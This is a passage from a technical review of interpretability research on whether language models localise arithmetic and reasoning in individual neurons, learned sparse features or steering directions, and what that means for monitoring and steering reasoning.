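The results were very different for academic subjects. The researchers sorted exam questions into quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. No neuron had more than 60% of its activity in one subject. Removing a subject's neurons lowered accuracy on that subject by an average of 12 to 18 percentage points more than removing random neurons did, and on the other subjects by 3 to 8 points more.

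On average, removing the neurons most selective for a subject damaged that subject more than others, so Armstrong and colleagues overstate the result when they call the damage flat. But removing the elementary-science neurons damaged every subject, and removing the quantitative neurons harmed other subjects about as much as quantitative ones. A probe could still identify a question's subject more than 85% of the time, so the models do contain information about the subject, even though removing the most selective neurons does not affect that subject alone.

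Armstrong and colleagues suggest that abilities use separate neurons when the
 text they are learned from differs. Chinese and Python use largely different tokens, while questions about biology and mathematics share most of their English words. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training models on different mixtures of text.

They also tested whether the neurons for languages and code matter for word problems. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

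| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 37.3% | 40.7% |
| Random | 36.0% | 29.3% | 34.0% |
| English | 37.3% | 16.0% | 32.0% |
| Code | 18.7% | 5.3% | 18.0% |
| Spanish | 32.0% | 29.3% | 30.7% |
| Chinese | 34.7% | 19.3% | 34.7% |

Removing the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points more than random removal did, even though the problems are in English. These figures are imprecise because the researchers used only 150 problems and one random set of neurons per model. Removing random neurons raised Qwen's accuracy, so removing its code neurons lowered accuracy by 17.3 points relative to random removal but only 12.0 relative to the intact model. Removing Llama's English or Chinese neurons also lowered its accuracy by at least ten points more than random removal did, so its ability to solve word problems seems fragile in general.

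Still, code neurons did the most damage in all three models. Programs and written solutions both contain numerals, operators and equals signs, and both require the model to keep track of values from one line to the next. The test cannot show which similarity matters, and the researchers did not test bare sums. Their result fits Han's finding that arithmetic and programming tasks share more neurons than tasks from different domains do. It also fits the evidence that Llama 3 8B uses some of the same neurons for sums written in symbols, words and code. If this overlap is general, the weights that Christ and colleagues removed may also be important for programming, which they did not test.

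### Addition alone

A single operation may be easier to separate than mathematics as a whole. Li and Subramani tested specificity on six tasks, one of which was adding two-digit numbers, such as 47 + 63. In Gemma 2 2B, about 850 neurons, or 0.4% of the total, were among the most important 10% in at least half of the sums. Setting these neurons to zero eliminated the model's accuracy on addition, while removing another task's neurons reduced it by less than a third on average.

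The other tasks showed a similar but weaker pattern. Removing a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than removing another task's neurons did, averaged over five models and all six tasks. A second method of estimating neuron importance gave a difference of 26.8 points. For one task, working out which of two people receives something, removing its recurring neurons had no effect.

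Addition also stood out when Li and Subramani used attention heads and whole feed-forward layers as their units. Each task's set of components was hardly specific to that task, so the researchers took each pair of tasks and removed only the components in one task's set but not the other's. For addition, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on sums and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks. No other task separated so well, but a 25% loss across several unrelated tasks is still considerable damage.

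These results are about calculation, since Li and Subramani did not test problems with several steps.

### Why the results differ

The four studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the answer.

| Study | What the researchers removed or altered | What "mathematics" meant | Other abilities tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and colleagues | 1.5% to 1.8% of weights | Mainly word problems with written steps | Reading, general knowledge, common sense |
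| Han and colleagues | 0.1% of neurons | Sums and equations, combined with logic and code | Language, physical and social reasoning |
| Armstrong and colleagues, subjects | 2% of neurons | Exam questions in quantitative subjects | Other exam subjects |
| Armstrong and colleagues, code | 2% of neurons, chosen for code | Word problems with written steps | English, Spanish and Chinese text |
| Li and Subramani | About 0.4% of neurons, for addition in Gemma 2 2B | Two-digit sums | Logic, finding information in a text, school science |

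Which weights count as mathematical depends on the comparison task. Christ and colleagues excluded weights that reading also needs. This could rule out much of what the two tasks share, such as understanding English, but still leave weights for writing numerals, equations or a series of steps. Excluding the weights that programming needs would probably have left a smaller set. Armstrong's academic subjects, by contrast, are difficult to separate because they all involve multiple-choice exam questions in English.

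The way researchers choose neurons also matters. Armstrong and colleagues recorded activity while the model read the questions without their answer options, so they may have found neurons that respond to a topic but do little to produce the answer. Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, and separated mathematics from other abilities more clearly with a share of neurons one-twentieth as large.

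Removing a larger set of neurons makes the effect look less specific to one domain. Han and colleagues repeated their test on Qwen2.5 32B with sets of different sizes and averaged the drops in accuracy across the four domains.

| Share of neurons altered | Fall within the domain | Fall in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
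| 5% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

The damage within the domain is about 13 times the damage elsewhere with the smallest sets, but less than three times with the largest. Li and Subramani found the same trend. When they built their sets from the top 30% of neurons for each example instead of the top 10%, the average gap between a task's own neurons and another task's neurons fell from 29.4 points to 18.1.

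Comparing the chosen neurons with a random set of the same size helps show whether they are necessary for an ability, but it is a poor test of whether they are specific to it. Most neurons do little on any given task, so removing almost any set of important neurons will do more damage than removing a random set, even if the model needs those neurons for everything. That may be true of the neurons that Mishra ranked highest for reasoning. A better comparison uses neurons that are equally important for some other ability, as Han and colleagues and Li and Subramani did. Li and Subramani also used random sets with the same number and type of components.

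Finally, the studies use "mathematics" to refer to different tasks. The separation from other abilities is clearest for bare sums, which require little reading and have short answers. It is weakest for exam questions, where the model may also need to recall facts, understand the wording and choose an option.

### How much a large set can show

If removing 1% or 2% of a model's neurons ruins its mathematics and leaves most other abilities intact, mathematics does not depend equally on the whole network. But it may still depend on thousands of neurons, since 2% of the neurons in Llama 3.2 3B is 4,587. A crucial group of 28, like the one Feucht and colleagues found for addition in Llama 3.1 8B, would make up only 0.6% of that set. The damage could come almost entirely from losing such a group, or from losing small contributions by thousands of neurons.

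One way to tell these apart is to shrink the set of neurons and see how quickly the effect disappears. Han's results give a rough indication, because halving the sets from 0.1% to 0.05% of the neurons reduced the damage within a domain only from 18.3 to 15.0 points, so the highest-ranked neurons have much more effect than the rest. But 0.05% of Qwen2.5 32B is still nearly 900 neurons, and the damage figures are averages over all four domains.

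A percentage of weights is even harder to interpret, because it does not show how many neurons are involved. Christ and colleagues found that the maths weights were spread roughly evenly over the layers of Llama 3.2 1B. If they were also spread evenly within each layer, a neuron with 6,000 weights would lose about 100 of them, and nearly every neuron would change a little. If they were clustered, a few neurons might lose almost all their weights while the others stayed intact. Either arrangement could add up to 1.5% or 1.8% of the model.

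None of these studies removed everything except the maths set to test whether that set is sufficient for mathematics. A model reduced to the weights that Christ and colleagues selected would almost certainly fail, because their method excludes the weights that are important for both mathematics and the other task. Those shared weights made up most of the original maths list, and a model needs many of them just to process the question.

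## Is the single neuron the right unit to look for?

Removing neurons is a fair test of whether an ability is localised only if the model stores that ability in individual neurons. An ability stored as one direction across a thousand neurons would look distributed in this test. Many interpretability researchers have therefore built tools that learn other units. In 2026 several teams compared these learned units with neurons, and the neurons did better than expected on grammar and single sums. Nobody has yet found a unit of either kind that reliably tracks reasoning rather than just the words that go with it.

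### Learned units

The case against neurons rests on superposition, the storing of more concepts than there are neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo it. This small network learns to rewrite a model's activations x, at one point in the model, as a sum of a few pieces:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed direction. Each f is zero or positive, and gives the strength of that direction in the current text. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

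‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + … + fₘ‖dₘ‖)

The first part is the error. The second is a charge for every feature in use, which keeps most features at zero.

In the earlier example, French text gave two neurons the activations (1, 1), and a number gave them (1, −1). An autoencoder could describe French text with one feature in the direction (1, 1), for a penalty of 1.41, or with two features that copy the neurons, (1, 0) and (0, 1), for a penalty of 2. It would therefore learn a feature for French. But if nearly all the French text in its training data contained numbers, French text would usually produce the activations (2, 0). Using separate features for French and for numbers would then incur a penalty of 2.83, while using a copy of the first neuron would incur a penalty of only 2. So the features depend on which properties occur together in the training text, as well as on the model.

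Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained a typical SAE on layer 19 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the written reasoning of its R1 model. The SAE had 65,536 features for 4,096 activations. On average, 85 features were active at once, and they accounted for 84.2% of the variation in the activations, so an explanation in terms of these features leaves out the other 15.8%.

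A transcoder also has a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, but it learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input, so researchers can use it in place of the layer. Each feature reads the residual stream along one direction and writes along another, much as a neuron does. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads at one layer and can write to several later ones.

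### Adding 36 and 59

The best-known result from these tools is an account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Anthropic, which develops Claude, described the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Its researchers built a replacement model, with a cross-layer transcoder in place of the feed-forward layers, and traced how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. To see what a feature responds to, they plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

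They found two paths that run side by side:

- Rough size: a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92.
- Last digit: a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer. When the researchers asked the model how it got that answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

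The last-digit feature is very specific, since only 200 of the 10,000 sums add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It also activates on text without a written sum, such as a reference to an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 gives the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. The reference doesn't contain the word "plus", so the feature responds to the calculation rather than to the vocabulary of addition.

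The same kind of feature can also contribute to a longer calculation. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 make the model more likely to output "9", but they also activate features that use the 9 as an intermediate step towards 27. This is closer to arithmetic reasoning than a single sum is, although the expression states both operations and their order. In the *Polymer* reference, the model has to recognise that it needs to add, and the Anthropic team left how it does so to future work.

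The account also describes the replacement model more directly than it describes Claude. A transcoder may split the computation differently from the layers it imitates, so the Anthropic researchers checked parts of the account by changing features in Claude itself, as in the *Polymer* example.

### Features for reasoning, or for "wait"

If learned features can respond to addition even when its vocabulary is absent, they might respond to reasoning too. Galichin and colleagues looked for such features in their DeepSeek model, starting from words, as Rai and Yao had done with neurons. They compared R1's written reasoning with reference solutions to the same problems. They then chose ten words that are far more common in the reasoning and that signal doubt, a change of mind or a new idea, such as "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively".

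They then scored each feature by its share of the total activation near those words (from two tokens before the word to three after it), compared with its share everywhere else. They lowered the scores of features that responded to only a few of the ten words. From the 200 highest-scoring features, they picked out 46 by hand that seemed to stand for uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

Next they amplified one feature at a time while the model solved problems, by adding the feature's direction at twice its highest recorded activation. The best feature raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more of the 30 problems. On a set of 500 competition problems, the best result was 95.4%, up from 93.2%. But they had chosen which features to test further by their scores on those same problems, so some of this gain is probably luck. Most of the amplified features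 also made the solutions longer, by up to 20.5%.

The features may produce these gains by taking part in reflection, or by making the model write "wait" more often, which leads it to check its work for longer. Ma and colleagues point out that simple changes to a model's wording can improve scores on such tests.

The team found none of the 46 features in the original Llama model, before DeepSeek's training. More than half appeared when the team continued the SAE's training on both the DeepSeek model and reasoning text. The features therefore seem to come with reasoning training, but the habit of writing "wait" does too, so the same doubt remains.

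Ma and colleagues designed a test to separate the two explanations. They required a genuine reasoning feature to be active on reasoning, stay active when the reasoning is paraphrased, and be inactive on other text that contains phrases typical of reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text.

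The first step was the word-insertion test described earlier, in which adding a few associated words to ordinary text activated 45% to 90% of the features. In the SAE that Galichin's team had trained, 77 of the 100 features responded to inserted words when the reasoning text was mathematical, and 59 did when it covered general questions. These figures include weak responses. If only large effects count, the share in the three main models was 23% to 66%.

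Features that ignored single words could still depend on longer phrases or on a style of writing. So the researchers gave 248 of them to Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, which proposed what each feature detects and then tried to disprove that proposal over up to ten rounds. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature to more than half its usual maximum, and it paraphrased real reasoning to bring the activation below 5% of that maximum. None of the features passed. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks", whatever came next.

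This is strong evidence against the individual features, with two reservations. First, a ten-round search for exceptions may find some for almost any feature, so it matters how often a well-understood feature, such as one for French, would pass the same test. Second, the researchers cut their texts into 64-token pieces, so a feature that tracks a plan over a whole solution would have had little chance to stand out.

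The sparse autoencoder's penalty on each feature may partly explain the failure. Ma and colleagues prove a version of the following argument. Suppose the activations for a piece of reasoning have two parts of equal length. The first is a cue, such as "wait", which lies along a single direction with size 1. The second is the content, which differs from problem to problem and spreads over 100 directions with size 0.1 in each. If the penalty subtracts 0.2 from every direction and sets anything smaller to zero, the cue keeps 0.8 and the content disappears. The same penalty can therefore lead a sparse autoencoder to find the words that accompany reasoning and miss the content that varies between problems.

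By the same argument, reasoning could be spread over many features, none of which tracks it alone, and Ma and colleagues do not rule this out. Their steering experiment is weak evidence either way. Amplifying the top feature in Gemma 3 12B cut accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard four-option science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the intervention probably damaged the model's ability to answer in the expected form.

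*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports damage of that kind in another model that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning. When the researchers suppressed the most active SAE features, the model's mathematical notation and the box around its final answer broke down along with its reasoning. They conclude that the model has no standalone reasoning module. However, suppressing the most active features is a crude test that might disrupt any long piece of writing.

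The token may also be too small a unit for reasoning. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* proposes features that describe a whole step of a solution, such as a change of direction. In the chocolate problem, the model decides to subtract 35 somewhere in one line of the solution, but it is hard to say at which token.

### The case for neurons

Earlier comparisons found that circuits built from neurons needed far more units than circuits built from SAE features. Arora and colleagues traced the gap to two choices in those comparisons that put neurons at a disadvantage.

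One choice was where to measure. Earlier work had used the entries of a feed-forward layer's output, after the layer has added its value vectors together and the contributions of separate neurons have merged. Arora's team measured the activations before this step, which are neurons in the sense used here, and this accounts for the hundredfold difference in circuit size mentioned earlier. The function f acts on each neuron separately, which they suggest encourages concepts to line up with neurons during training, whereas nothing similar favours one entry of the output over another.

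The other choice was how to estimate which neurons matter. Researchers usually do this much as Han and colleagues did, by multiplying the change in a neuron's activation by the slope of the answer's score. This estimate can be inaccurate because a network's response to a change is curved. The standard remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slopes at several points between two prompts, but the results are noisy in deep models.

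Arora and colleagues used RelP, which computes one gradient through a simplified copy of the model where the attention patterns and the nonlinear parts of each layer are fixed at their values for the current prompt. RelP also splits credit equally between two numbers that are multiplied together, as in a gated neuron. If 3 × 4 contributes 12 to the score, the usual rule credits each factor with 12, for a total of 24, while RelP credits each with 6.

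With both changes, the circuits of about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement were as small and as faithful as circuits made of SAE features. The researchers chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences per task and tested them on 40 other pairs. Neurons also have the practical advantage of being parts of the model itself, so they leave no unexplained remainder like the 15.8% in Galichin's SAE.

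Single neurons can matter in two-step questions like the earlier one about Dallas, as well as in simple habits like subject-verb agreement. One neuron in layer 23 helps Llama name a capital. Scaling that neuron alone made the model answer with the state, such as Texas, in most of 50 such questions. A single neuron can therefore control one step in a short chain of reasoning, but naming a capital is a much more uniform step than choosing an operation in a word problem.

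If neurons work as well as learned features, the features may partly be copies of neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared features with neurons in 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They counted a feature as matching a neuron if its reading and writing directions both had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with that neuron's. They treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units because they often have different meanings.

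In the later layers, features that matched a neuron accounted for roughly half of all feature activity, and for 82.8% in Gemma 3 27B. These features were also the ones that stayed stable across training runs. The researchers tested this by training pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting values, and counting the features that appeared in both.

| Features in each transcoder | Features found in both | Of these, features that match a neuron |
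|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

A transcoder about 30 times larger found only about twice as many stable features. Their number levelled off near 20,480, the number of neurons already in the layer when each sign counts separately. Most of the other features changed from one training run to the next, which makes it doubtful that they are parts of the model.

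The result was the same for arithmetic. Most of the transcoder features that write the result of a sum in Llama 3.1 8B matched neurons from the group of 28 that Feucht's team had found, and only the matching features had a strong effect. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of these features, accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%, close to the 24.1% that Feucht's team measured after removing the neurons.

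Transcoder features still do better than neurons at some things. The two researchers tested 1,500 two-word phrases and checked whether the best unit for each phrase was active on it. The best transcoder feature was active for 75.6% of the phrases, while the best neuron was active for almost none. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each had several unrelated meanings, while the transcoder had a clean feature for red that combined two to four neurons. Neurons are also clearest at their strongest activations, and at weaker ones they mix meanings more than transcoder features do.

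Features matched neurons closely only from about the middle of a model onwards. Calculation falls in that range, since the result of a sum appears in the second half of Llama. But Cheng and colleagues found that the choice between adding and subtracting emerged around layers 13 and 14 of 32, just before the midpoint. Neurons may therefore be a better unit for studying how a model calculates a result than how it chooses the operation.

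Whether the single neuron is a good unit also depends on the model, because training affects how easy neurons are to interpret. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model trained so that only a small share of its neurons can be active at once. For each of 100 random neurons, a second model wrote a description from the neuron's strongest examples, then used it to guess which of 20 new examples would activate the neuron. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time, a 43% improvement on the score for an ordinary model of equal quality. The ordinary model's score must therefore have been about 61%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

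### Searching ten million prompts

Most of these studies start with a task that a researcher has chosen. Shilov and colleagues instead looked for groups of neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses together, and only afterwards asked what each group does. Their search had three steps:

- Rank the neurons. For each of ten million pieces of text from websites, Wikipedia and mathematical pages, they estimated how much each neuron influenced the next word by multiplying its activation by the slope of that word's log probability. They kept the top five neurons in each layer.
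- Link them. Two neurons received a link if they appeared together in these lists far more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
- Split the network of links into groups. They did this at six levels of detail, because some groups are tighter than others, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

After the split, they took out 17 neurons that had appeared in the lists for more than a fifth of all texts.

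The researchers then tested the groups on another ten million texts. They measured how far each intervention moved the model's next-word probabilities, using a distance called the KL divergence. If the intact model is certain of a word, a distance of 0.2 means that its probability has fallen to 82%, and 0.7 means that it has fallen to 50%. A group explained a prediction if it passed three tests in some set of layers:

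- Removing the group moved the prediction by at least 0.7.
- Removing all the other neurons in those layers, apart from the 17, moved it by at most 0.2.
- Removing the group and the others together moved it by at least 0.7.

The third test is there because the second would be too easy in layers that do nothing for the prediction.

Thousands of groups passed, including the eight-neuron addition group and the 42-neuron multiplication group described earlier. The addition group lies partly in layer 18, where Feucht's team found the 28 neurons. The multiplication group helps with calculations such as "2*8=", with prime factors and with converting kilometres to miles, so it is not tied to one way of writing a product. The search did not target addition or multiplication, so these groups are better evidence than a set of neurons that researchers chose for their effect on arithmetic.

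In the earlier examples, the model without either group still produces a number of about the right size, such as 43 instead of 47. The groups may therefore supply the exact value, while other parts of the model determine that a number should come next and roughly how large it should be. Two examples are too few to be sure of this.

Shilov and colleagues tested every combination of the six neurons behind "an", the group that tolerates the loss of any one member, to see how the neurons share the work. Keeping just one of the six, a neuron in layer 14, reduced the distance from 4.56 to 0.68. That neuron produces most of the effect by itself, yet the other five can compensate when it is removed. The researchers call this redundant voting.

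They did not repeat this experiment on the arithmetic groups. Addition neurons may be less redundant, because the neurons in Feucht's group track different remainders and could not simply replace each other.

### How much the groups explain

The share of texts that the groups explain depends on how many layers each group must account for and how many neurons it may contain.

| Layers that one group must explain | Largest group allowed | Share of new texts |
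|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 128 neurons | 10.3% |
| At least 4 | 128 neurons | 8.7% |
| At least 12 | 128 neurons | 3.3% |
| At least 1 | 16 neurons | 6.7% |
| At least 8 | 16 neurons | 2.5% |

"Explained" is a modest claim here. In the first row, a group accounts for what a single layer adds to a prediction, with every attention head and all the other layers intact. Some texts also pass by chance, because the researchers tried many groups and sets of layers on each text and counted the text as explained if any of them passed. In a smaller version of the experiment, they shuffled neurons between groups within each layer. The shuffled groups explained 2.9% of texts, compared with 9.9% for the real groups.

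The table mostly describes everyday language, and arithmetic is a small part of it. When the researchers had a language model sort the groups by function, 42.3% fell into the class for common phrases. The class that contains arithmetic, copying and factual recall made up 3.7% of the groups and covered 2.9% of the texts that the sorted groups explained.

The unexplained 90% is harder to interpret. It is not the share of predictions that the model spreads over many neurons, for several reasons.

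The third test rules out any text for which the model doesn't need the chosen layers. For example, if later layers make up for the loss of layer 18, a group of neurons in layer 18 cannot explain the prediction, however well those neurons perform the task.

The result also depends heavily on the search method. In the smaller experiment, ranking neurons by activation alone, without the slope, lowered the share of explained texts from 9.9% to 2.7%. In the full experiment, using six levels of detail instead of the best single one raised the share from 5.7% to 10.3%. Further improvements could raise it again, such as relaxing the rule that each neuron may belong to only one group at a given level of detail. Under that rule, a neuron that is used for both addition and multiplication would have to be left out of one of those groups.

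The search is also more likely to miss rare abilities, because it links two neurons only if they appear together in at least five texts and more often than chance predicts. Because it analyzes only the last token of each text, it cannot find a mechanism that processes "ate" in one sentence and uses that information three lines later.

Even the real groups reached twelve layers in only 3.3% of texts, so small groups that account for a large part of the model's depth are either uncommon or hard to find. Shilov and colleagues speculate that a model has dedicated neurons for tasks that are frequent and need exact answers, because for those tasks the benefit outweighs the drawback of having neurons that do little else. They did not test this. If they are right, addition is a good candidate for a small group of its own, and planning a word problem is a weaker one because the plan changes from one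 problem to the next.

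## What does the answer change for controlling and monitoring reasoning?

Researchers can change the last digit of a sum by editing about a hundred neurons, if they know which digit they want. They can also make a model check its work more or less often, and predict fairly well from its internal state whether its answer will be right. Improving the reasoning is harder, because the right change depends on the problem.

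### No single push towards the right answer

Engineers can make a model less toxic by applying the same change on every prompt, as Yang's team did, but no single change corrects every sum. If the right answer is 22, the pointer on the circle with period 10 has to move forward by 36° when the model is about to answer 21, and back by 36° when it is about to answer 23. Over many errors of both kinds, the average correction is zero, so applying it to every prompt would fix nothing.

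Someone who knows the right answer to a problem can choose an intervention on the model to fit that answer. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, did this for additions such as 120 + 16 in Llama 3 8B. They patched the neurons in the second half of the model one at a time and selected the 320 with the largest effect on the answer. Setting these to zero cut accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while setting 320 random neurons to zero made no difference.

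The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict each digit of the result from the 320 activations, and used its weights to rank the neurons by their importance for each digit. To turn an answer ending in 6 into one ending in 7, they made two changes:

- They set the 50 most important neurons for results ending in 6 to zero.
- They set the 50 most important neurons for results ending in 7 to their average activations on sums with that ending.

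Edits of this kind worked 81.4% of the time for the last digit and 68.1% for the tens digit. For the hundreds digit, they worked only 39.0% of the time, even with the top 100 neurons instead of 50, and almost never on results below 200. The distance between digits also mattered. Changing a final 0 to a 1 worked 98.6% of the time, but changing it to a 4 worked only 29.9%. Du and colleagues suspect this is because the model arranges numbers in a circle, where 0 and 4 are nearly opposite. Last-digit edits were less reliable in a smaller Llama model (49.4%) and in the 70B model (42.3%).

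The same method corrected 213 of the 388 sums in which the model had got the last digit wrong. But the researchers had to supply the right digit, so the method only works when that digit is already known. The experiment is therefore more useful as evidence of what these neurons do than as a way to improve a model's arithmetic.

The side effects of editing neurons are only partly known. Zeroing the neurons for one digit also slightly lowered accuracy on sums with other digits, which Du and colleagues attribute to superposition. They did not test abilities other than arithmetic, or say whether the other two digits had to stay the same for an edit to count as a success.

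### A direction for each question

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested directly whether questions of the same type share a useful direction. They used 25 tasks, including GSM8K, logic puzzles and film recommendations. For each question, they built a direction in three steps:

- They had the model write a chain of thought and saved its state at every token after a late layer.
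- They copied each saved state into the last token of a second prompt, which asked for the answer alone. They labelled the state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it did not.
- They averaged the recovering states and subtracted half the average of the failed ones.

They then ran the second prompt again and turned its last state to point in that direction, without changing the state's length. The table shows average accuracy over the 25 tasks.

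| Model | Answer alone | Chain of thought | Question's own direction | Average direction for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 69% | 85% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52% | 77% | 86% | 50% |

A direction taken from a question's own chain of thought worked better on that question than the chain of thought itself, and the model wrote only about a tenth as much. The average direction for a task did not help, even on the questions used to compute it.

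The high scores need some caution, because the researchers used the right answer to decide which states were recovering. A typical chain of thought has about 200 tokens, many of them written after the model has reached a result, so a recovering state may already contain the answer. On a yes-or-no question, the direction might represent little more than "yes". A leaked answer can't easily explain the GSM8K results, where Llama still wrote out short calculations before answering. But because finding the directions requires the right answer, they can't yet be used to solve new problems. When Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a model to predict the direction from the question alone, accuracy stayed at the level of the plain prompt.

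Some models may still have a general direction for correctness that isn't useful for steering. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, used a number puzzle to look for one. The model gets six numbers and must reach a target with basic arithmetic. For example, given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, it can multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75. If it starts with 6 × 75 = 450, it reaches a dead end and has to go back. A program can check after every move whether the target is still reachable, so the researchers knew which steps kept a solution possible.

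They trained a model with only three million parameters on this puzzle, which made it cheap to test many directions in every part of the network. Probes predicted whether the final answer would be right better than chance early in a solution, and by the end their AUROC was about 0.94. (AUROC is the chance of scoring a correct case above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

Pushing the model in the same directions did not help. In the best results on 256 puzzles, steering corrected five answers and spoiled three or four others. One of these directions was a vector trained specifically to make right answers more likely. More frequent steering mostly spoiled more answers. A much larger model might behave differently, but the experiment shows that a probe can use a direction to detect whether an answer is correct even when steering along that direction doesn't help the model produce correct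 answers.

### Steering habits

Habits such as backtracking are easier to steer than correctness, because "more backtracking" means much the same thing on every problem. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek models trained to think at length. They used GPT-4o to label sentences in the models' solutions with categories such as backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing an example. To get a backtracking vector, they took the average activation around backtracking sentences and subtracted the average over all the text. On 50 new tasks, adding the vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

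These results measure how much of the text shows a behaviour. A model that backtracks more often might solve more problems, or it might only write longer solutions.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) also measured accuracy in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They noticed that much of the reasoning in three 32-billion-parameter models was rechecking. In 84% to 89% of solutions, the model proposed only one answer but proposed it about five to nine times. They asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposal, then subtracted the average internal state for low ratings from the average for high ones.

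Adding this confidence direction partway through a solution shortened the rest by about 1,300 tokens on average, with about four fewer proposals. Subtracting it lengthened the rest by about 2,500 tokens, with nearly five more proposals. Accuracy changed little either way. When the researchers added the direction from the start, solutions became 8% to 20% shorter, but average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. On the 2026 AIME competition, one model's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, or about six fewer correct solutions in 120 attempts. The researchers think the model became too confident at early steps where backtracking would have been useful. So the direction controls how often a model reconsiders, but doesn't make it better at reconsidering at the right times.

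Steering a base model can raise its accuracy considerably if a reasoning model is used to choose when to steer. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) paired each reasoning model with its base model, the version before reasoning training. For each pair, they sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step and trained one steering vector per kind for the base model. The base model then wrote the solution while the reasoning model processed the same text. When the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's state determined which vector to add.

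For models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, this method closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model. In the largest pair, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for the reasoning model. The researchers steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. For models trained to imitate another model's solutions, the method closed only 11% of the gap on average. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones. They add that their vectors may just have suited the imitation-trained models less well.

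Control tests show that the method depends on which vectors are used and where they are applied. For two of the pairs, the full method closed about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and a set of competition problems. Choosing among the vectors at random closed only 20% to 28%. Steering at random positions closed 28% of the gap for the larger model and made the smaller one do worse than with no steering. The method therefore still needs a trained reasoning model to choose among the vectors.

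Steering can improve reasoning on average without depending on the input, even if no direction represents correctness. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that a single trained vector at one layer can recover a substantial fraction of the gain from fully retraining a model to reason, and that this holds for many different layers. The vector is the same for every problem, so it cannot contain the answers. It may instead make useful habits more common in a model that already has the skills, which would fit the results for reinforcement learning.

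### Where to make the change

Finding where a model holds an ability may not show engineers where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports this problem for facts, such as the city a landmark is in. Locating facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching, gave no insight into which feed-forward layer would be best to edit to replace a fact with a new one. For one of the other kinds of edit tested, the tracing results had some relation to success, but knowing which layer was edited was a far better predictor.

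This is less puzzling given that each layer adds to the residual stream. Suppose a neuron in layer 5 raises the logit of "Paris" by 3, and nothing else affects the answer. Patching would correctly identify that neuron as the source. But an engineer could add a vector in layer 20 that raises the logit of "Rome" by 5, and the model would answer "Rome" with the original neuron still in place. Preference training seems to leave the toxic neurons in place in a similar way.

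In the same example, the edit in layer 20 works although the model never stored the fact there, so a successful edit is weak evidence of location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) raises this converse question in its title.

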